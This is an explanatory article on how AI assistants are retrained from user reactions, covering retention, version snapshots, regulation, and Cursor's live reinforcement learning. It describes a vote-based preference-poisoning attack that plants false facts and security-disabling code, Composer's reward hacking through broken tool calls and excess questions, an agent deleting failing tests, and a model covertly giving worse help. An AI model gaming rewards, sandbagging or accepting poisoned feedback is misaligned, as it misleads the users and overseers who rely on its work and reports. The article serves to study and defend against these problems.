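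Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic keeps the data for five years if users don't opt out. A complaint typed today could therefore help train a model in 2031. Neither OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Opus 5 gives a retention period. Under a separate rule, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its Fable models for 30 days by default. It does this for safety monitoring, explaining that some misuse shows up only across many requests.

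### How long does a reaction take to reach the weights?

The newest data used for GPT-6 Astra dates from 6 August 2026, and the model went on sale in the European Union on 3 September, so the shortest possible feedback delay was 28 days. Opus 5 used some data from July and was released on 23 July, so its minimum delay was at most about three weeks. Both figures are based on the newest data of any kind, and users' reactions may have had an earlier cutoff.

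Someone who reacts just after the deadline has to wait for another version. With about 60 days between Opus models and four weeks from the last data to release, the wait is nearly three months. A reasonable estimate for a reaction that goes into post-training is therefore one to three months. If ByteDance's Monolith sends out new embeddings every five minutes, GPT-6 Astra's best case is about 8,000 times that interval.

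Conversations that go into pretraining probably take longer. Opus 4.7 came out 75 days after the end of the month that Anthropic gives as its cutoff, and Opus 4.6 came out 158 days after the end of its cutoff month. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the four newest Claude models, which were released between September and November. Conversations that missed a cutoff had to wait for the next large training run, and these companies don't announce when those runs start.

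The estimate covers only reactions that a company uses, and many must go unused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses what share of conversations enters training, how old they are by then, or how much users' approval counts among the reward signals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summaries don't settle these questions. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index kept by the research group AIAL at Trinity College Dublin, covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but for which the group found none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL also objects to the wording "some data" collected up to a certain date. The objection applies to the delay estimated here, because a single late dataset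 would make the statement true.

### What can change without new weights?

An assistant's behaviour can change much sooner than its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. It made this edit late on Sunday night, two days after the rollout had finished and before it began restoring the old weights. OpenAI also uses this method for planned changes. According to its release notes, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating the system prompt.

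A system prompt can change a model's behavior more than a new version does. Anthropic tested how often its models acknowledge other points of view on political topics, both with no added instructions and with the system prompt it uses on claude.ai. Without instructions, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% of cases, about 4 percentage points less than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, at 45.7%. With the system prompt, Sonnet 5.5's figure rose by nearly 19 points, to 60.2%.

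A company can also change how an assistant responds by adjusting its settings, which requires no training. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and the company can change how long they spend on it. On 10 January 2026, it shortened two of the settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. The change also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, which people choose when they want more thorough work. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, so for 25 days the same model had spent less time on those users' problems.

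Anthropic can also change which model answers some users' questions by adjusting a filter, without changing any model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications, requests flagged by Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Anthropic has adjusted Fable 5's biology filter, which had stopped too many harmless requests.

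Public complaints can bring about such changes quickly. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave worse help with some machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts that researchers objected and Anthropic soon revised the rule. The model now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and the user is told which. The complaints led to this change through the judgement of people at the company, not through a reward signal.

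Developers also add and remove tools. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations of its Astra and Sol models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. A doctor could get a better answer from Sol that day than the day before, even though its weights were the same. In May, GPT-5.5 lost access to canvas, a ChatGPT feature for editing text and code.

### Snapshots and product names

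Whether users notice a new version depends partly on how they reach the model. Software companies usually use an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model specified in each request. A version with fixed weights and its own identifier is called a snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind an identifier such as "claude-opus-5" will never change, and that any new version will get a new identifier. The router, the safety filters and the software that picks words from the model's output can still change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

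Older Claude models had both a dated identifier, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and a shorter alias, "claude-sonnet-4-5", that pointed to the newest snapshot. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company usually moved the alias within a week of a new snapshot's release and advised developers to use the dated name in finished products. Since the 4.6 generation, the short name has identified a single fixed snapshot, so whether a short name can move to a newer snapshot depends on the model's generation.

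Model names in a consumer app are even less tied to a single version. "GPT-4o" referred to at least six successive versions in its first year, counting the original. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with a newer model. After the update of 29 October 2026, "GPT-6" referred to two versions at once. Free users got the updated version, which gave shorter and less flattering replies, while subscribers kept the earlier one until they reached their message limit, after which ChatGPT could switch them to the updated version.

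Fixed snapshots lengthen the feedback delay for people who use an assistant inside another company's product. Suppose a travel agency built its chatbot on the Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot dated 1 November 2025. Anthropic has since released five newer Opus models, but the chatbot won't use any of them until the agency switches, which it may put off because it would have to redo its tests. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027, so a customer who complained to the chatbot in its first weeks could wait more than a year for new weights.

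## Why are assistants released in versions and not retrained every day?

The travel agency could shorten its customers' wait by switching models sooner, but it couldn't buy a Claude model trained on yesterday's conversations, because Anthropic doesn't release one. People usually give five reasons why developers don't retrain assistants daily: users' reactions are too unclear, language changes too slowly to require it, the models are too big to copy, strangers could corrupt them, and safety testers need a model that stays the same. Unclear reactions and safety testing are the strongest reasons, and model size is the weakest.

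### Is a user's reaction clear enough to train on?

A recommender predicts what a user will do, and the user's action then tests the prediction. Suppose it gives an ad a 3% chance of a tap. The usual training objective for click prediction pushes the log-odds in proportion to y − p, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a tap and 0 otherwise. A tap pushes the log-odds up by 0.97 units, and an ignored ad pushes them down by 0.03. Nobody has to interpret the tap, because taps are what the model predicts, though the person may regret it later.

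A user's reaction often doesn't show whether an assistant's reply was good. After a reply of several hundred words, the user may write "thanks", ask a new question or write nothing. People stop writing after perfect answers as well as useless ones. A thumbs-down applies to the whole reply, though perhaps only one figure in it was wrong.

Data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, show how unclear such reactions are. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the bot's first 15 weeks. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 5% of its messages. Independent raters judged 90% of the liked messages to be good, but they also approved of 82.5% of the messages that drew no reaction, so a like added little information. Dislikes were more informative,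 but the raters still approved of 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. The raters may have missed things that the users knew, but a company that took every such flag literally would often have trained its model to avoid a reasonable reply.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model trains on such reactions every night. A small language model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store, and a simulated user commented on the results. Each night the model trained on the attempts a "judge" had accepted as successes. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed base model. Regular exams scored the model on 50 tasks it never trained on.

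When the judge knew the true outcome, the exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. In a run of one simulated year, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Nightly training on a model's own work can therefore be stable, at least on a narrow task. Nearly all of the gain came from learning to finish the purchase. The model bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks.

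The results were much worse when a second small model judged success from the user's words. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those runs had trained on one to three attempts in which the shopper was polite but didn't get the item. In one attempt, the judge gave the top score to the reaction of a shopper who had asked for size 6.5 loafers, got nothing, and thanked the assistant warmly for trying.

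Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. But it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22.

In the last experiment, a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking, so a better judge couldn't solve the problem. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models were very small and the users were simulated, and Kongsilp leaves open whether larger models would judge their own work better. But even a larger model couldn't tell from a customer's thanks whether the booking was changed, because the customer doesn't know.

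Unclear feedback is a lasting difference between assistants and recommender systems only for some tasks. Someone who asks an assistant about a legal deadline may not discover for months that the answer was wrong. But when a program can check the result, for example by running code the assistant wrote, training has a label almost as direct as a tap on a recommended item.

### Does an assistant go out of date?

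The contrast Liu and colleagues drew between users' fast-changing interests and slowly changing language holds for grammar but barely addresses facts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that its imaginary CodeBot, trained in January, would have no information about software libraries released in March or the coding conventions of the team using it.

A stronger reason for the difference is that a language model can take in something new without retraining, while a recommender typically can't. A new video typically reaches a recommender like Monolith as an identifier, a number the model can't interpret until training has produced an embedding for it. Liu and colleagues report that these identifiers had 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion, in one of ByteDance's production models. A language model builds all its text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 51,000 in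 the largest version of BlenderBot 3. The name of a newly released software library is made of tokens the model already has embeddings for, and the model can read the library's documentation as part of its input.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of web search on questions about recent news. The BlenderBot 3 chatbot could search the web, while OpenAI's InstructGPT relied on what it had learned in training. Human judges found BlenderBot's answer more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%. They rated the two about equally truthful (51% to 49%) and InstructGPT slightly more sensible. InstructGPT often avoided mistakes by replying that it hadn't heard any news on the subject, whereas BlenderBot sometimes copied errors from its search results.

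Skills that take practice are harder to supply through the input. Kongsilp's shopping model had a description of its job from the start, but before training it failed to buy anything in four out of five tasks. Daily retraining of shared weights would do little for local conventions, because they vary from team to team.

Recommender systems will probably continue to need updates more urgently than assistants do. A three-month-old assistant with a search tool is still useful, whereas Netflix's first-phase model lost about a fifth of its accuracy in two weeks. This difference explains why developers can wait to update assistants, but it isn't a reason against updating them more often if that became cheap and safe.

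### Is a large model too expensive to update?

Monolith reduces copying by sending only the embeddings that changed, about 400 megabytes a minute in its designers' example. Ordinary training of a language model changes nearly all of its weights at every step, so the developer can't save much by sending only the weights that changed. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes.

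That comparison is between a full copy and one minute's update, but daily retraining would require sending only one full copy a day. Monolith's updates, at 400 megabytes a minute, add up to 576 gigabytes a day. A full copy of the trillion-weight model is only about three and a half times that, and a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second would deliver it in 160 seconds. The developer has to supply every group of machines that runs the model, but it can switch the groups over one at a time so that the service never stops. It can also train an adapter and send only that. Kongsilp's nightly training on the shopping tasks took one to four minutes on a single graphics processor, although the model was far smaller.

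Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains one of its models on user interactions and deploys the new weights within hours. So neither training a model further nor copying its weights prevents a large laboratory from updating an assistant every day. Cursor's model may be smaller than the largest assistants, but the time needed to copy weights grows only in proportion to model size.

Daily updates of a general assistant would not necessarily be easy. They would cover only post-training, because pretraining on trillions of tokens takes far longer than a day. The developer would also need fresh, usable feedback on everything from tax questions to poetry, whereas Cursor needs it for code. The developer would have to test each new set of weights, and the lasting difficulty is finding out whether they are better. Moving the weights is at most a current limitation, and hardly one for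 daily updates.

### Can strangers teach it the wrong things?

The standard warning against continuous updating is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. Ingram (2016), writing in Fortune, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning" and quoted Microsoft's explanation that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

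What Tay learned is much less clear than its reputation suggests. Users produced many of the worst tweets by telling it to repeat their words, which doesn't require any change to the weights. Its Holocaust denial wasn't produced this way. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability" but did not say what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). Tay shows that a public chatbot attracts hostile users within hours, and that Microsoft's filters and small-group trials hadn't prepared it for them. It is weak evidence about the dangers of live training, because the public record doesn't establish that Tay trained on its conversations that day.

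BlenderBot 3 is trained in large successive batches, and "the model is not updated online", according to a footnote in its technical report. The report's title nevertheless describes an agent that "continually learns". During conversations, BlenderBot could change only its own input, by saving notes in a long-term memory.

Meta used users' reactions to train a new model, BlenderBot 3x, which it described in June 2023, ten months after the chatbot's launch. Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The researchers paid raters to check a sample, used those ratings and the users' own feedback to train a model that scores messages, and trained the chatbot toward high-scoring replies and away from low-scoring ones. Raters judged 94.4% of the new model's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. Training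 on feedback from a partly hostile public can therefore improve a model if the developer checks the feedback first.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how well such checks could be automated. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Its error rate was 4% when the users were honest and 31% when half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best filter reduced the error rate with trolls to 12%. It compared the labels in one part of the data with the predictions of models trained on the rest, then discarded suspicious labels and everything from users who disagreed with the predictions too often.

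The same filter failed against trolls who wrote only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, raising the error rate from 21% to 28%. A filter built for one kind of attacker can therefore help another, though the exact figures are rough because these training sets had only about 200 messages.

An attacker also doesn't have to be rude. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how an ordinary user could plant a false fact using only prompts and votes. The user asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples, and on tails that a wag is not a recognized species. The user upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one. The coin flip gets the model to give both replies, which is necessary because the attacker can't write training examples and can only vote on what the model says. Training can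 also change the model most when it gives the false reply sometimes but not always.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attack. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% after, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

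Ordinary users' votes did not dilute the attack much. In a test with false financial headlines, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share, so a large user base protects a company less than one might expect.

The attack was far weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual doses, it again said that wags don't exist. Even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Code was an exception, since after training on 200 malicious votes, the model included in 60% of its solutions a line that switches off a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it believe something new. With a second common training method,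 the effects were much smaller, about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

None of this was an attack on a commercial assistant, whose developer may filter votes in ways outsiders can't see. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need many false preferences to mislead training on stored feedback. But its survey of earlier work also lists attacks on training with live feedback.

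Hillel and colleagues assume that a company collects votes and retrains periodically, so release-based training is also open to this attack. But a slow schedule gives the company weeks to look for odd patterns in the votes, and the attacker has to wait one to three months to see whether the votes worked. If new weights arrived every few hours, the attacker could try a different prompt the same afternoon. Slow releases reduce the danger, but it will last as long as companies train on the public's reactions.

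### Does safety testing need a fixed model?

When a government institute tests an AI model, its report describes one set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the evaluation is no longer valid if the weights change with use.

In its main example, CodeBot refuses to write software that could break into a computer. Some users object that they are security professionals with a legitimate reason, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot trains on what satisfies users, it learns that objections to a refusal usually come from honest people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less often, without any attack, and the original test result no longer describes its behavior. The same weights produce both its skills and its refusals, so training on one can alter the other.

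The Initiative suggests four responses, none of which it considers fully developed:

- Drift limits would set a maximum measurable distance between the current model and the tested one, and trigger new tests when the model exceeds it.
- Update logs would record what the model learned in use, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to its cause.
- Separate components would keep the parts that encode safety behaviour stable while other parts learn.
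- Continuous certification would replace a single approval with monitoring by regulators for as long as the model is in use.

Kongsilp's experiment shows a weakness in the third proposal. The base model never changed, yet a few bad examples in the adapter were enough to stop the model from buying anything. Keeping the adapter separate lets the operator easily undo the damage by deleting the adapter, but it doesn't preserve the model's behaviour until then.

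Defenders of frequent updates can answer that each update can still be tested. A developer can save a checkpoint every few hours, run automatic tests on it and release it only if it passes. Users would still get a fixed model, but only for a few hours. Testing a copy also weakens one of the Initiative's concerns, that constant testing would become part of the training data and teach the model to pass tests, because the developer can keep the test conversations out of it. But a developer who discards every checkpoint that fails will still gradually select for models that are good at passing.

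Automatic tests would catch a sudden collapse. Each of Kongsilp's three failed runs would have failed a test the next morning, and the operator could have restored the previous adapter. A slow decline is harder to detect. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful test requests. The standard error of that score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If each update lowers the true refusal rate by 0.2 points, the drop is too small to detect by comparing each checkpoint with the previous one, but at four updates a day the rate will fall 20 points in 25 days. Comparing each checkpoint with the originally tested model, as a drift limit requires, would reveal the decline after about 14 updates, or less than four days.

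Other failures, such as rare ones, would go undetected in a few hours of testing even with the right comparison. If a behaviour never appears in 4,100 simulated sessions, the number that Anthropic ran for Sonnet 5.5, it could still occur in up to about 1 session in 1,400 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions). At 100 million sessions a day, that would be up to about 73,000 cases daily. A model released as a version could have the same undetected failures on its first day, but two months of use add evidence about the same weights. When the weights change every few hours, each report of a problem concerns a model that the developer has already replaced.

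Automatic tests also check only for problems that somebody has thought of. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in April 2025, and a general knowledge test would not have revealed the false belief about wags. People who talk to a model at length can notice problems that no test measures, but this takes days. Some harms appear only with time. A short live trial can show within hours that users like a more agreeable assistant, but it ends before anyone has had time to act on bad advice and regret it.

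The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually speed up testing. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, a developer could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. No current tool can do this for a model that keeps changing. Until one can, automation will shorten the tests for known problems, but outside evaluators and business customers will still need a model that stays the same long enough to examine.

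### How does the law treat systems that keep learning?

The European Union allows AI systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets a condition for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input. Suppose a hiring tool rejects graduates of a certain college. It never receives data on how well they would have done, and its next round of training confirms the bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such feedback loops can cause the data a model receives in use to drift away from its training data.

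Where appropriate, Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires measures against data poisoning, which would include malicious votes. A recital adds that developers should monitor their systems after release, partly to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These rules are not the reason ChatGPT and Claude come in versions, because a general assistant is not high-risk merely by being an assistant.

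Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a developer's further training of its own model counts as part of the same model's life cycle, so daily updates would not legally create a new model each day. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

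The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed procedure, which applies to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device that uses AI. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the methods and the device meets the performance criteria. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. The plans are optional, and the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), only makes recommendations.

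The procedure covers automatic updates, which JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* equates with continuous learning. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the manufacturer should state how often updates may occur. The manufacturer should also state whether updates will be the same for every device or, as Healthcare Dive reports, differ by clinic or patient.

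One FDA rule resembles a drift limit. Many manufacturers get a device approved by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before those changes, so a series of small updates can't lower the standard for the next device.

An assistant's developer would have trouble writing such a plan, because the changes in it have to be specific, limited and verifiable. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can name the new scanner whose images it will train on and the accuracy the program must reach. But a developer that trains on a day of general conversations doesn't know in advance which of the assistant's behaviours will change.

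## Which language-model products are already retrained from live use?

A company that trains its model for one kind of work can better predict what the training will change. The code-editor company Cursor says it has retrained two language models several times a day on programmers' reactions: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a person types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. The evidence outside coding is much weaker. Elon Musk promised in February 2026 that Grok, his company xAI's assistant, would improve every week, but there is no public evidence that its weights changed weekly or that users' feedback drove the changes.

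### Learning when to suggest code

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning). Pressing the key is about as clear a reaction as tapping on an ad, and it usually comes soon after the suggestion.

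Cursor's engineers wanted to reduce wrong suggestions, which distract people. A more accurate model would solve only part of the problem, because sometimes the code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, and the editor should then suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, used a separate filter to decide when to hide suggestions. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter applied logistic regression to 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the person had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid making suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

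To explain the training, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so a model that maximizes the reward will show the first and withhold the second. The company can set any other threshold t by giving 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

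The training uses a policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here is the Tab model. The standard formula is:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, and a is the model's action, which is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. R is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses it. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights, and E stands for an average over the model's actions.

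The formula is easier to follow if the model has only two options, showing one particular suggestion, with probability q, or showing nothing. An acceptance then raises the log-odds of showing the suggestion by 0.75(1 − q), a rejection lowers them by 0.25(1 − q), and showing nothing leaves them unchanged. The average change per request is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where p is the probability that users would accept the suggestion if they saw it. With q at 50%, that is +0.0375 if p is 40% and −0.0375 if p is 10%.

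The factor q(1 − q) also makes the model slow to learn about suggestions it rarely shows. If it shows a suggestion only 1% of the time, the upward push at a 40% acceptance rate is about 25 times smaller than before. A model that has stopped making some kind of suggestion therefore gets almost no evidence that programmers would now welcome it. Recommenders have the same problem, since they learn little about videos they don't show.

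The average in the formula covers only actions that the current model takes. After an update, the stored reactions are to the previous model's suggestions. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each old example by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, but the correction adds noise. If the old model made a suggestion 1% of the time and the new one makes it 20% of the time, each old example of it counts 20 times, and a few chance reactions can dominate the result. Cursor therefore collects on-policy data by giving the new model to users. Rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests at Tab's average rate.

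The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept 303 and reject 487 instead of 700. The gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve.

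A company can also use acceptances without retraining the language model. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a controller that changes how long a coding assistant waits before showing suggestions, depending on how often programmers accept them.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code, so one request can involve many steps. Developers train such agents mainly in simulated coding environments, which must closely resemble a real user's computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Users are even harder to simulate than their computers. Kongsilp's shopping experiment used simulated users for convenience, but a company that trains a model on simulated users also trains it on the simulation's errors about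 how people behave.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor avoids that error by training on real sessions. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint over billions of tokens of use, and data pipelines turn these responses into rewards. The training system then updates all the model's weights. Engineers test the new checkpoint for significant regressions, using a set of tests that includes the company's own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and deploy it if the results are good.

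Cursor's whole cycle takes about five hours. That is 60 times as long as a five-minute update in Monolith, but less than a hundredth of the 28-day minimum for GPT-6 Astra. Most users react within an hour of an edit, so a complaint made in the morning could affect the model the same evening. The new checkpoints go to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor pick the model.

Training on Composer's sessions needs large batches because any one reaction is weak evidence of the model's quality. A programmer may be annoyed because the edit was bad, the request was unclear or the project was already broken. Averaging over more sessions reduces this noise only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many sessions.

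Cursor needs many sessions because it wants to detect small changes. For example, a better model might cut the share of sessions containing a complaint from 10% to 9.7%. With 1,000 sessions per model, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, more than four times the improvement. With 100,000 sessions per model, it would fall to about 0.13 points, less than half the improvement.

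A large batch normally takes so long to collect that the data may come from an outdated model. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data would make it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. For example, if users liked somewhat shorter explanations from the old model, repeated training on those reactions could keep shortening explanations that users already found too brief. Fresh reactions would push the model back towards longer ones. Cursor has enough traffic to collect a batch that is both large and recent. Kuaishou's test of OneRec also favoured on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained, although it compared only two versions of the model.

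### Did the updates make Composer better?

Jackson and colleagues report the results of an A/B test on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved in a test on real users' work, but the engineers don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. They also don't explain how they identify a dissatisfied message or why the model became faster. Edits contribute to Composer's reward, and dissatisfied messages probably do too, so the first two rows may mainly show that training improved the measures it targeted.

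The share of edits that survive can rise even when users lose useful edits. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10. Users keep 82% overall. If the agent stops making risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users lose ten edits that they would have kept. Composer started avoiding risky edits at one point. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the A/B test before or after correcting this, or whether they measure surviving edits per edit made or per request.

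### Two ways around the reward

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer. One involved tool calls, the structured commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed task lowered the reward only if all its calls were valid. Composer began to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

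Broken calls can spread even if training never rewards them. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A valid attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0. Training therefore makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely, so other outputs become more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalized. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but this mechanism doesn't require intention. They fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

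Tab's reward has the same structure. Showing nothing earns 0, so the model withholds suggestions that would earn a negative reward on average. This behaviour is intended in Tab, but the engineers had accidentally given Composer a similar way to opt out.

In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it can't be penalized for code it doesn't write. The engineers couldn't simply penalize every question, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would eventually have made further questions a bad choice, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share, but hasn't published the new formula.

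The two cases differ from the noisy feedback in Kongsilp's experiment, where the judge misread what users meant. Even a clear reaction from Composer's users to a broken tool call would have made no difference, because the system threw the example away. The rules for keeping, discarding and scoring data are therefore part of what the model learns from, even if the engineers who write them think of them as infrastructure.

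### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that the model will find it harder to get away with cheating. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. Each attempted hack therefore effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition leads to a better model.

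The last claim is true but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The bug-report argument is stronger. Simulated tests can share a blind spot with the agent. For instance, if they check a calculation on only three inputs, an agent could pass by writing the three answers into the program, but a customer who tried a fourth input would soon discover the fault.

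Users can object only to what they notice. If a programmer asks Composer to repair a failing test and it deletes the test instead, they will complain if they read the change. If they see only that the remaining tests pass, they may keep the edit, and the system will record a success. The same would happen with code that works but lets an attacker read customers' data. The programmer may not discover the flaw for months, and the customers, who suffer most, aren't using Cursor.

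The reward also has to reflect the objection. A recommender such as Monolith can use a key to match a late purchase to the ad that led to it. Tracing a software failure to the edit that caused it is harder, because several people may have changed the code by the time the failure occurs. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long Cursor keeps checking whether an edit is still in the codebase. If it checks for only a day, a flaw that appears after three weeks can't lower the reward for the edit that caused it.

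Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. Users' reactions to broken tool calls never affected the reward. The engineers noticed that Composer was asking too many questions because they monitored how often it made edits, which they could also have done in a simulation. Live use exposed the agent to situations in which both problems appeared, but people at the company still had to find the problems.

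Training on live use also exposes users to reward hacks while engineers are still looking for them. In simulated training, a reward hack doesn't affect customers until the model is released. With a five-hour update cycle, it can reach customers' projects within hours, although the company can also deploy a fix within hours. The tests before each deployment may also miss gradual changes. For example, an agent that asks slightly more questions after each update could pass a coding benchmark every time.

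Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background for hours and to get feedback that is less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. That should make it harder for an agent to be rewarded for an edit that looks good but breaks something elsewhere. But a person who checks only the result sees less of how the agent reached it, so shortcuts that leave the result looking right may be easier to miss.

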